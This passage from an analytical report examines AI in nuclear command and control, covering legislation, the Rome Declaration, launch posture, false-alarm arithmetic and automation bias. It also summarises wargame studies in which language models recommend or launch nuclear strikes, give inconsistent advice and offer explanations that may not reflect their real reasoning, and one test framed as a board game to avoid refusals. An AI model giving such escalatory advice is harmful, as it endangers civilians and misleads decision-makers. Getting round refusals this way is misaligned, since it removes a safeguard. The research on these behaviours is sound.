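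The participants also knew that the automated system was real and switched on. An actual government would have to prove this to its enemies, who might suspect a bluff. Schwartz and Horowitz think most leaders will avoid automating nuclear use because it is dangerous. They worry more about a country that fears losing its leadership to a sudden strike, or one that is losing a conventional war. They see their findings as a reason for international agreements to limit automation in nuclear command, and an American dead hand would make such agreements harder to negotiate.

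### Where advice becomes a decision

Apart from Lowther and McGiffin, the two camps agree that a human must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Shanahan sees a growing international consensus on this, and Peters quotes him with approval. Cox and Williams insist on a human in the loop for targeting as well as use, which brings them close to Kimball. But the agreement may matter less than it seems. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* describes the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi as "low-hanging fruit", because national leaders are very unlikely to give this power to a computer anyway.

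Supporters of adoption disagree over how much AI should do before a human decides. Mineiro would use it heavily early on, to identify objects and recognise patterns, and less as the choice of a response approached. She did not want AI to help draft the response itself. Cotton wants tools that give the president options sooner, and Peters would have a model compare nuclear strikes by their likely results. All three would say that a human decides, but under Peters's proposal the president would do much less of the thinking himself.

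AI also makes responsibility harder to assign. Mineiro said the person who made the decision would always answer for a failure. But when Williams asked whether investigators could always trace who was ultimately responsible if AI had contributed to the president's picture of events and something went wrong, Mineiro said they could not always do so.

An audience member asked whether AI that explained its reasoning would help. Scharre said it would be a breakthrough if engineers could look inside a model and see why it gave an answer, but that they were far from being able to. Today's language models can produce an explanation on request, but it may not be the real reason for the answer, so an officer who read it could become more confident without knowing any more.

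Neuman wants a human in the loop because AI is only as good as its data, and nobody can tell from the output whether the data are corrupt. As with a firebreak, that human needs a separate source of information to check the output against. In Peters's example, a commander might read in a model's output that one strike has the best chance of ending the war. He is free to recommend another, but he would have to explain why he had overruled the model, probably within minutes and perhaps with only his own judgement to go on.

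## The case that voluntary restraint is not enough

A president could withdraw most US limits on AI in nuclear command without asking Congress or any other government. Some people who worry about AI therefore think American caution will not last unless lawmakers or diplomats make it binding. Others doubt that rules on software are the right remedy. They think the main danger is plans to launch missiles within minutes of a warning, and would change those plans first. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association holds both views.

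### Putting the human-in-the-loop rule into law

Kimball said in July 2026 that "changeable national policies and executive orders are inadequate", and that the country needed new laws and international agreements. Guerra, who worked with Congress on nuclear risk for the advocacy group Win Without War, makes the case for legislation in more detail in *Modernizing Arms Control* (2024). Her main example is the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but depends on each administration to renew it. An act of Congress would stay in force until Congress changed it.

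Events since 2022 partly support this argument. The human-in-the-loop rule survived the change from Biden to Trump, but its wording changed in 2026, and Biden's 2024 framework may no longer bind any agency. A statute would have kept the wording constant and removed the doubt about whether the framework is still binding.

Guerra supports the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous AI Act, a bill from Senator Markey and Representative Ted Lieu. It would bar federal spending on autonomous systems that select or engage targets for nuclear weapons, or launch those weapons, without "meaningful human control". Guerra says the bill defines this as requiring a person to be directly involved in choosing the targets and in deciding when, where and how to use the weapons. That definition is more specific than the current rule.

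However, the bill seems to cover less than the current rule. The 2022 promise included actions critical to *informing* the president's decision. A program that filtered satellite warnings, or drew up strike options for a general to approve, would probably comply with the bill because a person would still choose the target and when to strike. Congress could write into law the part of the promise that officials were least likely to break. Guerra herself calls a human in the loop "necessary, but not sufficient". She would also separate early-warning software from the command system, set different rules for different levels of autonomy, and fund research into making AI's reasoning easier to inspect.

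She also acknowledges that a law would be a less useful bargaining chip than a policy in talks with China, presumably because a president can trade a policy for concessions. When she wrote, China's defence minister had refused to meet his American counterpart, so she preferred to pass a law as an imperfect confidence-building measure. The disadvantage looks small, because the United States has publicly promised human control since 2022 without asking for anything in return and so has little left to trade.

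### Whether a statute would hold in a crisis

Nobody could get a court ruling in the minutes after a missile warning. A president who wanted to ignore the law could also claim that Congress has no right to tell the commander in chief how to respond to an attack. Presidents of both parties have made similar claims about the War Powers Resolution of 1973, which limits their use of troops without congressional approval, and judges have mostly avoided settling the dispute. An officer might refuse an order that seemed illegal, but would have very little time to decide and might not know what software had shaped the order.

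A ban on spending has most of its effect long before a crisis. Presidents find it harder to dispute Congress's control of money than its authority over their decisions in war. If the Pentagon cannot pay engineers to connect an AI program to launch equipment, the president will not have such a system to switch on. The bill Guerra supports is a ban of this kind, and it would be fairly effective against an American dead hand, which would take years and many contracts to build.

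The law would be weaker against software that the Pentagon had bought for another purpose. Suppose STRATCOM's staff have a planning program for conventional war and, late in a crisis, use it to rank nuclear targets. The Pentagon would not have paid for a forbidden system. The staff might still have broken the law, depending on how carefully someone had checked the ranking, but Congress would find out only afterwards, if at all. To cover this case, a law would need something like the Federation of American Scientists' proposal for new tests and authorisation whenever a tool moves into a more sensitive role.

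### The Nobel laureates' appeal

The most prominent call for an international ban came from a meeting of more than 200 people at Castel Gandolfo, the papal summer residence near Rome, from 14 to 16 July 2026. International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, which won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1985, was one of its two initiators, according to the group's own *Global Nobel Laureates Call for the Abolition of Nuclear Weapons* (2026). The Catholic news site Aleteia, in *Nobel laureates call for end of AI-assisted nuclear arms race* (2026), counted 30 Nobel laureates and prize-winning organisations at the meeting and 20 leading figures in AI, including some from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

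According to the Australian National University's *Professor Toni Erskine speaks at Global Nobel Laureates Assembly*, the laureates present, including the physicist Brian Schmidt, signed the Rome Declaration at the city hall on the last day. Two Peace Prize winners, the former Colombian president Juan Manuel Santos and the Congolese doctor Denis Mukwege, also signed. The organisers do not appear to have published a full list of signatories. The journalist Djinis lists other attendees, such as Kim Stachenfeld of Google DeepMind, but attendance does not show that they signed, let alone that their employers agreed.

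The full text, Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), sets out six principles, which range from the education of young people to a coordinated slowdown in the development of the most advanced AI. Its requests on nuclear weapons are:

- No automated system should ever make the final decision to launch a nuclear weapon.
- Governments should adopt a treaty "prohibiting the reckless integration of artificial intelligence into nuclear command, control, and launch systems".
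- Nuclear-armed states should carry out fail-safe reviews, so that AI is less able to take control of their forces or manipulate them.
- They should lower alert levels, extend decision time, move away from launch on warning, and prevent cyber operations against nuclear command.
- They should negotiate the verifiable and irreversible elimination of nuclear weapons "within an agreed and time-bound framework".

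Little in the Rome Declaration was new. At the signing, David Gross, a Nobel laureate in physics, called its suggestions simple and said people had heard them before, according to Independent Catholic News' *Nobel Laureates sign Rome Declaration on Nuclear Weapons and AI*. A year earlier, 13 laureates and 40 nuclear experts had issued 13 calls to action in Chicago, the University of Chicago reported. Nikita Gryazin, a fellow at the European Leadership Network, considers the Chicago text more specific than the Rome one about human control and decision time. Clarke (2026) reported in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* that the Rome organisers accepted their appeal needed urgent follow-up.

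### What a treaty would cover

The word "reckless" would cause trouble in a treaty, because no government thinks its own use of AI is reckless. Negotiators would have to replace it with a list of banned uses or a test that officials could apply. "Meaningful human control" is no easier to define. In *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War* (2026), Pugwash, an international association of scientists that helped to organise the meeting, reports that speakers kept returning to this problem.

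A ban on automated launch would be much easier to write, but it would miss the software that informs and advises leaders. IPS Noticias' *De la era nuclear a la era de la IA* (2026), an account of the meeting, describes that software as the more immediate danger. The proposed treaty mentions command and control as well as launch, so it could cover some of this software. It would probably cover a program that ranked options for the president, but it might not cover an intelligence program that supplied data for the ranking, or software that plans a conventional attack on a shared communications centre.

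Governments would also struggle to check compliance. Lin's objection that inspectors cannot tell what a computer does is strongest for decision support, where a banned program and a permitted one might run on the same machine. Treaties can also end, as when the United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and when New START, the last treaty limiting the US and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026. A treaty would still be harder to abandon than a presidential policy, because governments usually have to give notice before withdrawing, while a president can change a policy overnight and in secret.

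To address the problem of decision support, Kimball wants nuclear-armed states to report regularly to a standing group of government experts on the AI tools in their nuclear command systems and on how they limit the risks. The proposal builds on UN General Assembly resolution 80/23. The group could then discuss further limits. In his September editorial, Kimball says the reports should be compulsory and also calls for independent audits of whether armed forces follow best practice.

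Reporting could cover more software than a ban, because a government could disclose a tool without giving it up. A government could easily leave something out, but if it reported every year, it would have to keep its account consistent, and foreign experts could ask why a program had disappeared from the list.

Audits would be much harder to arrange. Kimball does not say who would carry them out, and anyone who learned enough to judge whether warning software was safe would also learn how to fool it. No nuclear power is likely to give foreigners that knowledge. Each country could use its own cleared inspectors instead, but Kimball notes that governments have no agreed definitions or rules, so the inspectors would first need a standard to apply.

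| Instrument | Who could end it | AI it would cover |
|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop policy | Any president | Informing and carrying out a nuclear decision, as officials interpret those words |
| The bill Guerra supports | Congress, through a new law | Autonomous systems for targeting and launch |
| The treaty proposed in Rome | Any member, for itself, by withdrawing | "Reckless" uses in command, control and launch, still undefined |
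| Kimball's reports and audits | Depends on the agreement that set them up | Any AI tool in nuclear command, but only to disclose and check it |

### Changing the launch plans

The argument about nuclear posture avoids most of these difficulties. Suppose software reports a missile attack that is not happening. A president who plans to launch before the warheads land could start a nuclear war by mistake, while one who plans to wait will learn within about half an hour that the report was false, because no warheads will arrive. This holds whether the cause was AI, a faulty chip or data from an exercise, so nobody has to inspect the software or define meaningful human control.

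Kimball wants nuclear-armed states to abandon plans for prompt retaliation. In the European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026), Gryazin supports de-alerting, or making weapons slower to launch, for instance by storing warheads away from their missiles. Storing warheads separately would be harder to reverse than a promise, because crews would need time to put them back and foreign satellites might see them doing it.

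A change in US plans might also affect what China does. According to Guerra, many Chinese experts believe that American readiness to launch while under attack is the main source of instability between the two countries and pushes China to make its own forces faster. She warns that these experts may not know what their own military is planning, so a US change might influence China less than they suggest.

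Waiting to launch carries serious risks. An enemy attack could destroy most of the roughly 400 American missiles in silos, and could kill the president or cut his links to the submarines before he gave an order. De-alerting adds another risk, because a country that began putting its warheads back on missiles during a crisis could appear to be preparing to strike. Waiting is safe only for a country whose remaining weapons would survive. A government that feared that AI could find its submarines and mobile launchers would be reluctant to give up prompt launch, so posture changes may depend on limits on AI.

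Kimball also wants nuclear-armed states to agree that the sole purpose of nuclear weapons is to deter nuclear attack. He pairs the two proposals, but they address different dangers. A sole-purpose declaration would not have helped in November 1979, because the screens showed a nuclear attack. It would matter more if an AI-planned conventional strike disabled satellites that also serve nuclear forces. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to non-nuclear attacks on American warning and command systems, and a sole-purpose policy would rule that out. A declaration by the United States alone, though, would be the kind of changeable national policy that Kimball considers inadequate.

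### Allies and disarmament

A sole-purpose declaration could also unsettle US allies. South Korea faces North Korea's large army and chemical weapons, and the Baltic states border Russia. Their governments may believe the possibility of an American nuclear response helps deter a non-nuclear attack. If they lost that protection, they might want more American troops or, in the worst case, nuclear weapons of their own. The Biden administration considered a sole-purpose policy for its 2022 review and rejected it as too risky, citing the damage that rivals' non-nuclear weapons could do to the United States and its allies. It kept the policy as a long-term goal.

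Ending launch on warning should worry allies less, because it would change only how soon the United States answered a nuclear attack. It would also do more to stop a false alarm from starting a war. Advocates could pursue it separately and avoid much of the argument with allies.

Another objection is that linking AI to disarmament could delay progress on both. Ruth Mitchell, who chairs IPPNW's board, argues that the integration of AI and nuclear weapons "cannot be reversed" and that "we must eliminate nuclear weapons" for that reason. Her premise is doubtful, because governments can remove a program from a warning centre or decide not to install it, even though they cannot erase the knowledge of how to build AI. Disarmament would also take many years, and the armed forces are choosing their software now.

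Guerra gives two examples of how linking military AI to nuclear disarmament has hindered agreement on AI. Signatories of the treaty that bans nuclear weapons opposed any mention of those weapons in the 2023 political declaration on military AI, because they thought it would imply acceptance of them. In talks among the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), China responded to American calls for openness about AI by citing the five powers' duty to pursue disarmament. The NPT's 2026 review conference ended without an agreed outcome, so making an AI agreement conditional on disarmament could delay it for a very long time.

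Kimball hopes that a smaller step on weapons would make agreement on AI easier. He proposes that the five powers freeze their long-range launchers at current numbers. He puts these at fewer than 800 each for the United States and Russia, about 550 for China, including unfilled silos, and about 96 for Britain and France together. Satellites could verify much of this freeze, but they cannot verify limits on software. China might object to a limit that left it with fewer launchers than the United States or Russia.

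Gryazin proposes working on AI and disarmament in parallel, with different tools for each. While diplomats negotiate a treaty, governments could exchange their principles for human control, announce exercises that involve autonomous systems, and agree on how to contact one another after an AI incident. At a minimum, he wants leaders to know when an assessment comes from AI, be able to question it, and have the time and authority to disregard it.

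His model is the Vienna Document, under which European and North American states exchange military information and announce large exercises. It is politically binding but not a treaty. In February 2022 Ukraine used it to ask Russia to explain the troops gathering near the Ukrainian border. Russia did not answer, and invaded later that month. The invasion also violated the UN Charter, which is legally binding, so a government determined enough to ignore a voluntary measure may also ignore a treaty.

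## What the evidence says about AI and nuclear risk

Laws, treaties and slower launch plans have drawbacks, and AI is a reason to accept them only if it makes nuclear war more likely. There is little evidence on whether it does. No two countries have fought a war with nuclear weapons on both sides, so researchers cannot compare crises with and without AI. They have tested how language models behave in fictional crises and how people respond to advice from machines. They can also draw on the history of false alarms and arms races. Much of the rest is reasoning about what officers and governments would probably do.

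| Claim | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| People sometimes follow wrong advice from a machine | Experiments, and accidents such as the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 |
| Language models often escalate in simulated crises | Experiments |
| False alarms happen, and people with other evidence can stop them | History, from 1979 to 1983 |
| Rivals misjudge each other when a weapon is new | History of earlier weapons |
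| AI would reduce false alarms of a nuclear attack | Reasoning; there seems to be no public test on real warning data |
| AI would give a president more time to think | Reasoning |
| A country whose submarines AI could find might use its weapons early | Reasoning |

### The arithmetic of false alarms

In this example, which uses invented numbers, 1 warning period in 1,000 contains a real attack. A warning system detects 99 per cent of attacks but raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of periods without an attack. The table shows the results over 100,000 periods, and how they change if better software cuts the false-alarm rate to 0.1 per cent.

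| Invented numbers, per 100,000 warning periods | 1% false alarms | 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Real attacks | 100 | 100 |
| Attacks that set off an alarm | 99 | 99 |
| Quiet periods | 99,900 | 99,900 |
| False alarms | 999 | About 100 |
| Chance that an alarm is real | About 9% | About 50% |

The first system sounds accurate, but about ten of every eleven alarms are false because quiet periods are so much more common than attacks.

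Supporters of adoption can point to the second column, where the better software would spare officers about 900 false alarms and make each remaining alarm much more likely to be real. If the system also caught every attack, the chance that an alarm was real would rise only from 9.0 to 9.1 per cent. The case for AI in early warning therefore depends mostly on whether it can reject misleading signals, such as the sunlit clouds of 1983.

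Advocates of caution can cite the same column. Half of the improved system's alarms are still false, but an officer who knows that it stays silent in 99.9 per cent of quiet periods could easily assume that an alarm is almost certainly real. Suppose officers and the president would act on 1 in 10,000 of the old system's false alarms. Its 999 false alarms would then lead to an average of about 0.1 mistaken launches. If they trusted the new system more and acted on 1 in 1,000 of its false alarms, its 100 false alarms would lead to about the same average, so the extra trust would cancel out the improvement.

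The result also depends on how likely an attack was before the alarm. If only 1 period in a million contained an attack, an alarm from the better software would be real about 1 time in 1,000. In a severe crisis, the chance of an attack might be 1 in 10, and even the worse system's alarms would then be real about 92 per cent of the time. Petrov reasoned this way when he doubted that anyone would start a war with five missiles. This dependence also means that an intelligence error could make a false alarm more dangerous. If an AI summary wrongly convinced leaders that war was near, a routine false alarm an hour later would seem to confirm it.

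Adding a second, independent system would help more than the better software. If two systems each had a 1 per cent false-alarm rate and officers acted only when both raised an alarm, there would be about 10 false alarms per 100,000 periods, and about 91 per cent of joint alarms would be real. However, officers would miss about 2 attacks in 100 instead of 1. As in the event tree, most of the benefit disappears if the two systems share a fault.

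Engineers can replace only some of these invented numbers with real ones. They can measure false alarms from years of peacetime data, but they have no data from a real attack. An attacker would probably also try to deceive the sensors, and according to AI Frontiers, engineers have found it very hard to protect AI from this kind of manipulation. A program trained on peacetime data can learn to flag anything unusual, but it may then also flag exercises, faults and unannounced rocket launches.

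### Whether people would notice a wrong answer

The tenfold increase in trust is also invented, but experiments show that people do rely too heavily on machines. In 1999, Linda Skitka and two colleagues gave some volunteers in a simulated flight task a very reliable but imperfect computer aid. These volunteers monitored the flight less well than those without it. They missed events that the aid did not flag, and sometimes followed its advice when it contradicted their training and other instruments that were working correctly.

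In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on an identification task with a military setting. Some received advice from a human analyst and others from an AI. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Automation bias appeared among people with a little knowledge, then levelled off among those with the most. The results also depended on the difficulty of the task, participants' self-confidence, and whether the adviser was described as highly competent.

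These results suggest that a short introduction to AI could make officers more trusting without making them better at spotting mistakes. But the volunteers in both experiments had nothing to lose, while warning officers would know that millions of lives might depend on their answer. That could make them more careful, or more anxious to share the responsibility with a machine. Researchers have begun to compare civilians with future officers, such as those at the US Military Academy in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), but there seems to be no published experiment of this kind on missile-warning crews.

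*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) describes a wargame by Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues at Stanford whose participants were more like the people who would advise a president. The researchers divided 214 national security experts into 48 teams, each of which advised the US president during a fictional confrontation between an American carrier group and Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. The teams first had to recommend rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The researchers varied how accurate they said the weapon was and how well trained its crew was.

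Neither difference had a detectable effect on what the teams recommended. The experts may have been cautious about any new autonomous weapon, or paid too little attention to its reliability. With only about 12 teams for each combination, the researchers could also have missed a moderate effect. In the second half of the game, the weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties. The teams then adjusted their responses based on whether China seemed to want escalation.

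### The King's College London simulations

The best-known experiments use language models in place of people. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the King's College London study that Peters cites, Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The models played 21 games totalling 329 turns.

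On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced what they intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the other side's capital and population. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, meaning a limited strike on a military target, in 95 per cent of the games. All-out nuclear war was much less common:

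| Share of each model's games | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened or went beyond a strategic strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

All-out war happened three times. Gemini chose it once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme nuclear move, and the game's accident rule turned it into all-out war. This rule gave each nuclear-level move a 5 to 15 per cent chance of becoming more severe, and only the side that made the move knew the escalation was an accident.

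The models never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when they were losing. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent reduced its level of force in only 25 per cent of the 268 cases where Payne could observe its next move. Nuclear threats would be a poor way to end a crisis if real leaders responded as the models did, but the games cannot show that leaders would.

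The rules explain part of the violence. The side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory, and a side that gained enough territory won. A threat to destroy cities counted in full only after somebody had used a nuclear weapon, so the scoring rewarded nuclear use. In one scenario, the models were told that an enemy attack was imminent and that success required "decisive nuclear action". In others, they were told that backing down would make allies defect or rivals bolder. The models lost forces in the fighting, but the score did not include civilian deaths.

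Payne also had no human players for comparison, so the 95 per cent figure does not show that AI is more willing than people to use nuclear weapons. The experiment is better evidence of how much a model's behaviour can change. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The games with deadlines also had different stories, so Payne could not fully isolate the effect of time pressure. Even so, someone who had tested GPT-5.2 only in games without a deadline would have thought it far more restrained than it was.

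### The studies of 2024

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) established the basic method two years earlier. In each simulation, one language model played all eight invented countries for 14 days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear strikes. The researchers ran each of five models ten times from each of three starting points: a neutral one, an invasion and a cyberattack.

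The researchers scored each action from -2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear attack. All five models escalated at the start, and none de-escalated significantly over the two weeks, even in the neutral scenario. GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26 in that scenario, and scores in some simulations jumped by more than half in a single day, with no clear pattern.

GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 used them in about 0.1 to 0.2 per cent of their actions. All four had been trained with human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers to make it more helpful and less harmful. The fifth model, a version of GPT-4 without that training, used them in about 7 per cent of its actions. Its stated reason on one occasion was "We have it! Let's use it." No company would sell such a model as an adviser, but the result suggests that ordinary safety training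 made a large difference.

Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with human experts by having GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o play the Taiwan crisis game. The game had no nuclear options. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the human teams did, GPT-4 matched them on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more willing than the humans to let the new weapon select targets automatically, but all three models more strongly preferred to hold fire unless the other side fired first.

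The models were poor substitutes for a team of advisers. When the researchers had them write out the team's discussion, the simulated advisers agreed with one another too easily. Describing all the advisers as pacifists, or as aggressive sociopaths, made no significant difference to the decisions, though real teams of pacifists and sociopaths would presumably have differed more about whether to open fire.

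Rivera, Schneider and their colleagues wrote that people in comparable wargames usually take more steps to calm a crisis than the models did. But in Schneider's earlier games about weaknesses in nuclear command, some groups of human players launched a nuclear attack. None of these studies gave people and AI the same nuclear crisis, so they cannot show whether AI is more dangerous than human judgement.

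### Newer models

Later tests suggest that the problem persisted as models improved. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that Xu and colleagues found results similar to Rivera's in 12 newer models, including Claude 3.5 and OpenAI's o1.

The largest test so far is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026). The researchers work at CSIS and Scale AI. Scale AI has developed AI decision systems for the US government, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. The team wrote 151 scenarios, then varied which country the model advised and how urgent the crisis sounded, which produced 9,514 versions. Each of eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, answered every version five times, for about 380,000 answers.

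About half the scenarios described a crisis in which the model had to choose between doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons. Each model chose nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8 to 22 per cent. The models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea, but only 10 per cent when advising the United States. That difference may partly reflect what the models had learned about each country's actual policies.

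The same model often gave different answers to the same question, and all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the crisis questions. In 24 per cent of cases, a model's answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear recommendations. An officer who asked only once would not know that asking again might produce a different recommendation. Consistency did not guarantee restraint, since Gemini was the most consistent model and also chose nuclear use most often.

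Jensen and colleagues had neither human answers nor correct answers to compare with the models' answers. Their multiple-choice questions also left out options such as consulting allies or asking for more information. When they added "None of the above" to a small sample of crisis questions, the models chose it 19 per cent of the time, but they usually then proposed something close to one of the original options.

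The language a model reasons in can change its advice. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models by telling them to help an invented country win a game against an opponent that had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. In a version where the country was already winning and did not need a nuclear strike, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched one in 12 of 30 runs in English and in none of 30 in Japanese. In the Japanese runs it often mentioned moral costs or civilian deaths, which the instructions had not mentioned.

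Five other models launched in most runs in every language. The instructions said the country's leaders expected to win, and a strike guaranteed victory, so the models may just have played the game well. Touchent presented the test as a board game because several models refused to answer direct questions about a nuclear strike. Avoiding those refusals also removes a safeguard that a real user might encounter, though a military customer could ask a company for a model that refuses less often.

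Elbaum and Panter (2025) reported more encouraging results in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, which repeated the neutral version of Rivera's simulation with a small model that had little safety training. When they told the model to think about ways to de-escalate before it acted, its average escalation score fell by 57 per cent and it stopped using nuclear weapons. Reducing the randomness of its answers lowered the score by 48 per cent. Elbaum and Panter concluded that calls to restrict language models in national security were premature.

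Their result shows that users can make a model more restrained with almost no effort. The model's behavior also depends heavily on the user, who could presumably make it more aggressive with a different instruction. They tested only one model, with ten runs per setting, and did not measure whether the simulated countries achieved their aims, so a model that always recommended surrender would have scored very well.

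### Why the nuclear figures differ so much

The studies appear to disagree about how often models use nuclear weapons, partly because the researchers counted different things:

| Study | Rate of nuclear use | Counted per |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | 95% | Game, if either side used one |
| Rivera and colleagues | 0 to 0.2%, or about 7% without safety training | Action |
| Jensen and colleagues | Under 2% | Answer to a single question |
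| Touchent | 0 to 100%, depending on model, scenario and language | Final move of a game in which a launch always won |

A low rate of nuclear use per decision can become a high one over a whole crisis. GPT-3.5 used nuclear weapons in only 0.2 per cent of its actions in Rivera's neutral case, but that came to an average of 1.2 nuclear attacks per simulation because eight countries each took several actions a day. Similarly, if two players each independently chose nuclear use 1.9 per cent of the time, the highest rate Jensen and colleagues found, the chance of at least one use in 15 turns would be about 44 per cent. Choices in a crisis are not realistically independent, but the calculation shows that a rate below 2 per cent is not necessarily reassuring. Payne's scoring and scenarios probably account for much of the remaining gap between 44 and 95 per cent.

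### The objection that no government would delegate a launch

The commentary in AI Frontiers argues that these simulations test the wrong thing, because no leader will let AI decide whether to use nuclear weapons. It says that the choice is political, that politicians are too confident in their own judgement to give up the most important decision of their lives, and that voters would punish an elected leader who tried. It cites a finding that only 3 per cent of Americans think people should trust information from AI almost all the time.

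It adds that armed forces have little need for AI in a nuclear attack. They want it for conventional wars, where they must find and strike thousands of moving targets, while most nuclear targets are large and chosen in advance. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese armed forces found none for nuclear decision-making. Secret projects might not appear in such requests, but the result fits the other evidence that China wants its leader to keep control of its nuclear weapons.

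Soviet leaders apparently rejected a version of Perimeter without a human crew, which also gives the objection some support. The Schwartz-Horowitz experiment gives one reason to doubt it, because a government might automate a threat to make an opponent back down. Still, the objection is a convincing answer to headlines about AI starting a nuclear war by itself.

The commentary's argument is less convincing as a criticism of the researchers, who mostly agree with it. Payne writes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions, but expects them to influence the choice of targets, assessments of escalation and communication in a crisis. Jensen and colleagues are also concerned with the information and options that reach a leader. The commentary replies that leaders would not blindly follow advice that contradicted their own judgement. But, as Shanahan warns, AI might already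 have shaped what those leaders believed.

In the simulations, the models made the choices themselves, with no person to question or overrule them. Wargames played with and without an AI adviser could test how a model's advice affects human decisions. Jensen and colleagues call for research on how people and models interact, and for people to answer their study's scenarios. Until someone does this work, the simulations can show that a model gives unstable or aggressive advice, but not how much that advice would raise the risk of war.

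### Arms racing, miscalculation and machine speed

The AI Frontiers commentary argues that AI is making nuclear war more likely, but through human decisions. One of the three routes it describes is an AI arms race. Countries have often tolerated being behind in other weapons. Germany launched 17 large warships to Britain's 29 between 1908 and 1912 and still challenged the Royal Navy, and China has deterred the United States with about 600 nuclear warheads against 3,700. Leaders may be less willing to accept second place in AI because they fear that whoever gets ahead will stay ahead for good, so each side spends more and feels less secure.

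The history of arms races supports the point about insecurity, but the link to nuclear war is based mostly on reasoning, as is the argument about AI that could find submarines. Nobody knows whether a lead in AI would be permanent, but leaders could act on the fear that it would be, even if they were wrong.

*Miscalculation* has more historical support. In the 1950s, Americans believed that the Soviet Union had far more bombers, and then far more missiles, than it did. According to the commentary, these errors contributed to the Cuban missile crisis. AI is harder to assess than bombers, and governments could also be wrong about their own systems. Before the First World War, many European officers thought that railways and fast-firing artillery favoured the attacker, and they learned otherwise only after the fighting began.

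AI also makes deception easier. According to the commentary, American and Pakistani leaders have reacted to AI-generated images online and helped spread them. Armed forces are also preparing to mislead each other's AI systems, and they are unlikely to reveal in peacetime how their own work. The first real test of how rivals' systems interact could therefore come during a crisis.

The third route, *machine speed*, concerns weapons that leave leaders less time to decide. The commentary's main example is the hypersonic glide weapon, which a rocket carries to high speed before it manoeuvres towards its target. These weapons can stay out of radar view longer than ordinary missiles, and the commentary predicts that they will cut decision time from 15–30 minutes to less than ten. It also says that leaders under time pressure tend to fix on the first ideas they hear. In the Cuban missile crisis,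 some of the most dangerous American proposals came in the first days, and Kennedy's advisers had time to reject them.

This is good evidence for the value of time, but weaker evidence against AI. Countries were testing glide weapons before the recent advances in machine learning, and would probably have built them anyway. The estimate of less than ten minutes also needs caution, because infrared satellites can still detect the rocket at launch. Glide weapons mainly shorten the time left after radar confirms the attack. A president who insisted on that confirmation might have only a few minutes to decide, so officials could be tempted to rely only on the satellites and the software that interprets their data.

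## Whether other nuclear powers would follow

Even if American warning software were perfectly safe, a false alarm from Russian or Chinese software could still lead to a nuclear attack on the United States. Advocates of American restraint therefore hope that other nuclear powers will adopt similar restraint. The best evidence that they had followed the American example would be a change in how they build or run their command systems, but outsiders can rarely see such changes. The public record consists mostly of promises, which are weaker evidence because a government may promise only what it was already doing.

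### The promises of 2022 to 2024

Britain and France needed little persuading. In June 2022 the British defence ministry stated that people would keep political control of the country's nuclear weapons however it used AI. A month later Britain, France and the United States promised, in a joint paper to that year's NPT conference, to keep humans involved in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use. The United States did not publish the Nuclear Posture Review, which contained its own version of the rule, until October.

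American officials had been working on the idea since 2021, and the texts are so alike that the American, British and French governments probably agreed on the wording together. But the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) records that Britain and France called the rule their long-standing policy. American diplomacy may have persuaded them to publish it, but there is no sign that it changed how they run their forces.

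The 2023 Political Declaration on military AI was an American initiative, but its final version left out an earlier clause on nuclear weapons, and neither Russia nor China joined.

A similar clause appeared a year later in the "Blueprint for Action," which about 60 governments endorsed in Seoul in September 2024 at the second summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The blueprint called for human control over nuclear use, and the United States, Britain and France endorsed it. China did not, though it had supported the milder text from the first summit, held in The Hague in 2023.

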